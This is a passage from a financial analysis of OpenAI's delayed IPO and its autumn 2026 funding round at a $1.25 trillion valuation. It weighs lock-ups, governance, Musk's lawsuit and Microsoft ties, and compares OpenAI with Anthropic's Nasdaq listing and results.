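A listing would convert the Series C preferred shares into common stock. At a trillion-dollar valuation, their holders would lose almost nothing, because the right to take back $687.69 a share is worth little when each share sells for $807. But they would no longer have that protection if the price later fell below $687.69.

A listing would also replace OpenAI's negotiated price with a daily market price. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese bank Resona Holdings, told Bloomberg that it would put a transparent market price on much of what SoftBank owns. SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% the day after the delay was reported, partly because that market pricing now looked further off.

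If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, a 15% fall would return it to its March valuation. SpaceX's shares fell by more than that from their offer price to their low. The same percentage fall as SpaceX's would take OpenAI to about $777 billion, or $627 a share, leaving every investor in the round with a paper loss.

Most of the March investors could not sell as soon as OpenAI listed. SpaceX let insiders sell some shares in August, but its main lock-up lasts 180 days and ends on 8 December, when existing holders may sell up to about 798 million shares. Many of those holders could not sell when the price reached $225. If OpenAI lists on 30 June 2027 with a lock-up of the same length, the March investors could start selling on 27 December 2027, almost 21 months after the round closed.

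They would also need enough buyers. At $807 a share, the round's shares would be worth $143 billion, roughly three times what all US listings raised in 2025. Large holders would probably have to sell over months or years, but selling slowly on an exchange is still much easier than finding a private buyer and agreeing on a price for each block of shares.

### Friar's doubts, Musk's lawsuit and the Foundation

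Friar reportedly preferred a 2027 listing from the start. She told associates in October 2025 that the company was aiming for that year, and by spring she was arguing that its spending commitments and the burden of public reporting meant it needed more time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* describes her as questioning whether Altman's timetable suited the company's long-term finances.

When she and Altman jointly denied a rift, PitchBook (2026) took the denial as a sign that the reports were nearly right, but by that reasoning any executive's denial would support the report it denied. OpenAI ended up with the date she reportedly wanted, which is better evidence for the reports. In her April interview, she declined to give a timeline and said she wanted the company to be ready.

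Musk's lawsuit was the most dangerous obstacle to going public. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money early on, wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. Anyone buying shares would have had to consider whether a judge might cancel the corporate structure under which OpenAI had issued them.

On 18 May a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Kat Liu of IPOX, a research firm that follows new listings, told Reuters that this "removed a major obstacle". OpenAI announced its filing three weeks later. The verdict was based on the deadline, so the jury did not decide whether the conversion had been proper.

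The Foundation still controls OpenAI, and OpenAI does not seem to regard this as a problem to fix. Public shareholders would own part of a company whose board a charity appoints. Investors already accept a similar arrangement at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, but he gets richer when Meta's shares rise and has no legal duty to a charitable mission. The Foundation's large stake also gives it a strong interest in the share price, but its mission may sometimes require it to act against that interest.

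Altman defended OpenAI's governance structure in September, telling Fortune that the company had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". A public benefit corporation can make such decisions, and a prospectus would have to list that among the risks. Outlook Business notes that Reuters had already named the structure as a concern for investors. How much less they would pay for the shares because of it won't be known until the shares are offered.

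### Microsoft and the remaining problem of price

OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft but still depends on it. Microsoft's exclusive licence has ended, and Rolfes adds that OpenAI's payments under their revenue-sharing deal are now capped at a total of $38 billion through 2030, so OpenAI will keep more of each sale once it reaches the cap. But in documents for the March round, OpenAI warned investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". The S-1 would have to explain these terms in far more detail than the public has seen.

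That leaves the price. In July, Rolfes worked out how much annualised revenue OpenAI would need to be worth $1 trillion. At the 34 times revenue that investors paid in March, $29 billion would be enough. At Anthropic's 20.5 times, OpenAI would need $49 billion, which he expected to take 12 to 18 months. OpenAI reached $50 billion by the end of September. (Anthropic's way of counting revenue makes its multiple look low, so the fair requirement was probably smaller still.)

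Revenue has therefore passed the mark Rolfes set, well ahead of time, and the listing is still months away. Investors have become less willing to pay high multiples, and some told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list below the $1.25 trillion it is now seeking privately, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*. If the new round closes at $1.25 trillion, a listing at Altman's $1 trillion would give the March investors a 17% gain, but the newest investors would lose a fifth of their money.

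## What investors offered in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI had first asked for a valuation of more than $1.25 trillion. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It lowered the valuation in October, and by early November it had also lowered the amount it wanted to raise.

| When reported | Amount sought | Valuation | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | Early talks |
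| 20 October | About $30 billion | Over $1.4 trillion | Meetings with large funds |
| 23 October | About $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | Commitments expected within about a week |
| 6 November | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion received |
| 1 December | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | More time for investors to decide |

OpenAI may have first sought an even higher valuation. Two investors told Reuters that it had initially wanted $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

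OpenAI was in a hurry to raise money because Anthropic planned to list in mid-November and was seeking investment from many of the same funds. The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say* quotes one person as saying that OpenAI also wanted to finish before Anthropic's filings led to comparisons. Edward Best, a capital markets lawyer with no role in the deal, suggested in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO* that OpenAI might prefer to set its price without a rival's price as a benchmark.

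OpenAI got a little over a third of the original $30 billion in time. Investors had wired roughly $11 billion by 6 November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. They included T. Rowe Price and Coatue Management, a US investment firm. The article also names SoftBank, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm Founders Fund and a group of backers from the United Arab Emirates, and CNA adds MGX of Abu Dhabi. In December the Financial Times still listed several of these investors as expected participants, so some may not have paid by then.

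The rest of the money was supposed to follow within weeks. On 1 December the Financial Times, citing half a dozen people, reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise it. Stephan (2026) reports in *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* that some investors resented that OpenAI had presented the lower price as a favour. An adviser to wealthy people said this was the first AI lab's round in which none of his clients wanted to invest. Critics also questioned OpenAI's annualised revenue figures and its non-binding spending commitments, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

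An OpenAI spokesperson replied that annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter and that the business part of it had doubled, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI går back 45 miljarder dollar* (2026). Both figures run only to the end of September, just before growth stalled.

That also matters for the $11 billion, because the investors who paid by 6 November had heard a forecast that went wrong within weeks. In October OpenAI had told investors that annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Growth in a straight line would have brought it to about $63 billion at the end of November, but it was still $50 billion, 21% lower.

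On 4 December, OpenAI was still trying to raise the $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

### A lower target and a higher price

CNBC's sources said that the $1.25 trillion was a pre-money valuation, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). Most other reports say only that the round "values" OpenAI at that sum. The difference is small, because the new money is small:

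- If $1.25 trillion is pre-money, the existing shares have gained 46.7% since March ($1,250 billion ÷ $852 billion).
- If it is post-money and includes $20 billion of new investment, the existing shares are worth $1.23 trillion and have gained 44.4%.

The right comparison is between March's post-money valuation and the autumn's pre-money valuation, since both cover the shares that existed before any new investment in the autumn. The March round implies 1,238.9 million shares, so a valuation of $1.25 trillion is about $1,009 a share, up from $687.69. Any shares that OpenAI has issued to staff since March would lower that price slightly. At about $1,009 a share, the extra shares for which Amazon paid $35 billion, in purchases completed in July, would be worth about $51 billion.

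OpenAI cut its asking price by 11%, but its valuation still rose by almost half. Similarly, if Larkspur's founders sold shares at $5 last year, ask for $8 this year and settle for $7, they have cut their asking price by an eighth, but the shares they sold last year are now worth 40% more.

Revenue explains why investors would accept a large increase in OpenAI's valuation but resist a larger one. If the valuation had grown as fast as annualised revenue since March, it would have reached almost $1.8 trillion. The autumn investors paid 25 times annualised revenue, about 30% less than the 35.5 times paid in March.

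### What $11 billion of buying shows

OpenAI tried to sell $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion but found buyers for only $11 billion, less than 1% of the company. On a stock exchange, the price would have fallen until somebody bought the rest. OpenAI instead kept the price and extended the deadline. Some investors accepted the $1.25 trillion valuation, but selling all the shares would probably have required a lower one, and nobody has published an estimate of how much lower.

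Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided all but about $12 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March, so the fall to $11 billion in the autumn overstates how much investors' enthusiasm has cooled. The autumn total nearly matched that $12 billion at a price 47% higher, although it includes an undisclosed amount from SoftBank.

At least five of the seven firms named in the reports had also bought shares in March, and existing owners have a reason to want a high price. If SoftBank revalues its 13% stake using a company valuation of $1.25 trillion, it can report a gain of about $52 billion, however little it invested in the autumn. CNBC reported that the Emirati investment might come with a deal to supply OpenAI with computing capacity, so those investors could be paying partly to gain OpenAI as a customer. As in March, T. Rowe Price's purchase is better evidence that the price reflected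 what investors thought OpenAI was worth. But its clients also owned OpenAI shares already, and it bought before the news that growth had stalled.

### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic's IPO gave investors a public price for a similar company. In early October, prospective buyers had discussed valuing Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that their estimates fell to $1.4–1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4% on 5 November. OpenAI's $11 billion had arrived by the next day, so its investors were valuing it at about as much as others were then discussing for Anthropic, a larger company with much smaller losses.

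Anthropic's offering then beat those last estimates. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, and it sold about 19% more shares than planned, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement at the same price brought the total to $107.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Joins Direxion's Trillions ETF* (2026) gives a later total of $119.5 billion. The extra $12.2 billion is 15% of the public offering, the usual size of the option that lets underwriters buy more shares.

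Suppliers also invested in Anthropic. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) names Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers in the $26 billion private placement. But the public offering raised three-quarters of the original $107.3 billion.

Anthropic's shares closed on 1 December at $110.76, a third above the offer price, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026). Exame reports that the company listed at $1.5 trillion and was trading at about $1.4 trillion at the start of December, but these valuations count different shares. The $1.5 trillion is fully diluted, so it includes stock options and restricted stock, while the $1.4 trillion appears to count only existing shares.

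The table shows both measures. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the price and market value for 3 December. Missing values are calculated by assuming that the number of shares stayed the same.

| | Share price | Existing shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First day's close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
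| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Close, 1 December | $110.76 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Record, 3 December | $122.18 | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

By the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic was worth roughly the $2 trillion that investors had first expected. Valuations in private rounds usually include options, so the fully diluted column is the fairer comparison with OpenAI's $1.25 trillion.

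An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the companies' valuations should not be within 20% of each other. At Anthropic's offer price, OpenAI's valuation was 17% lower than Anthropic's. By 1 December it was nearly 38% lower, although OpenAI had not changed its price. OpenAI still couldn't fill the round, even at this larger discount to Anthropic.

### The two companies' results

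Anthropic's figures in this table come from its filings, as reported by Khaleej Times, Exame and Mint (*Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100*). OpenAI's come from the investor documents and press reports described earlier.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 49% | 47% |
| Operating loss, July to September | About $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
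| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| Revenue, January to September | $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $50 billion (November) | $81 billion (October) |

OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about equally fast up to September. Anthropic then added $10 billion of annualised revenue in October alone, a rise of 14%, while OpenAI added almost nothing in two months.

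OpenAI lost about 24 times as much as Anthropic in the quarter, which is the strongest reason to pay less for OpenAI's revenue than for Anthropic's. OpenAI can fairly object that counting cloud sales the way Anthropic does makes Anthropic's revenue look larger, but the method doesn't change the losses. A company that counts the full price as revenue also counts the cloud platform's cut as a cost, so its operating loss is the same under either method.

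Investors in the autumn round valued OpenAI at 25 times its annualised revenue, while Anthropic was valued at 18.5 times at its offer price. By 1 December, a rally in Anthropic's shares had raised its multiple to about 25. That multiple would be higher if Anthropic counted revenue the way OpenAI does, so OpenAI may by then have been slightly cheaper relative to revenue.

Anthropic's share price is too jumpy to give a precise value for OpenAI, however. Applying Anthropic's multiple to OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $820 billion at the low of 25 November, less than the March valuation, and about $1.36 trillion at the record eight days later. The offering also put only about 7% of Anthropic's existing shares on the market. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, notes that 11 of the 15 biggest US listings since 2006 were below their offer price a year later, and that two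 customers supply nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. (His own company builds software on Anthropic's models, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems.)

In early November, market conditions were a reasonable explanation for OpenAI's difficulties, since investors were marking down Anthropic and the chipmakers at the same time. That explanation became less convincing as Anthropic recovered. On 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported the stall in OpenAI's revenue, Oracle fell 9.5% and CoreWeave 12.2%, but Anthropic rose 4.1%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. The technology analyst Luke Lango told Kiplinger that demand had probably shifted between companies rather than collapsed.

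### Other signs of the price

Secondary trades provide only limited evidence of OpenAI's value. Forge's estimate in June was $908.81 billion, only 7% above the March valuation. Later trades near $1.24 trillion almost match the autumn round, but they are not independent of it. People who trade private shares read the same reports as everyone else, and a seller who knows that Coatue is investing at a $1.25 trillion valuation will ask for a price close to that. The trades are also small, so they show that a few holders could sell at about that price but provide little evidence of whether OpenAI could raise another $9 billion.

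In September the price of a derivative tied to OpenAI's shares implied a valuation of $1.6 trillion. Such a derivative pays out according to what the shares turn out to be worth, but the buyer doesn't get any shares. When few people trade it, a small amount of money can move its price a long way, so this price deserves the least weight of all these signals. Within weeks, investors with billions of dollars to spend had declined to buy actual shares at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

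Only two investors warned the Financial Times about a listing below $1.25 trillion, which they said could happen if market sentiment was poor. Anyone who may buy shares later also benefits from talking the price down now. The warning is still somewhat credible because the unfilled round also supports it.

Pejic (2026) goes much further in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. He expects OpenAI to list at far below $1.25 trillion and says it is in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than the last one). He asks why anyone would choose OpenAI over Anthropic without a heavy discount. OpenAI's losses make that hard to answer, but how much a discount would hurt existing investors depends on when they bought. The price would have to fall 32% from $1.25 trillion to reach what the March investors paid.
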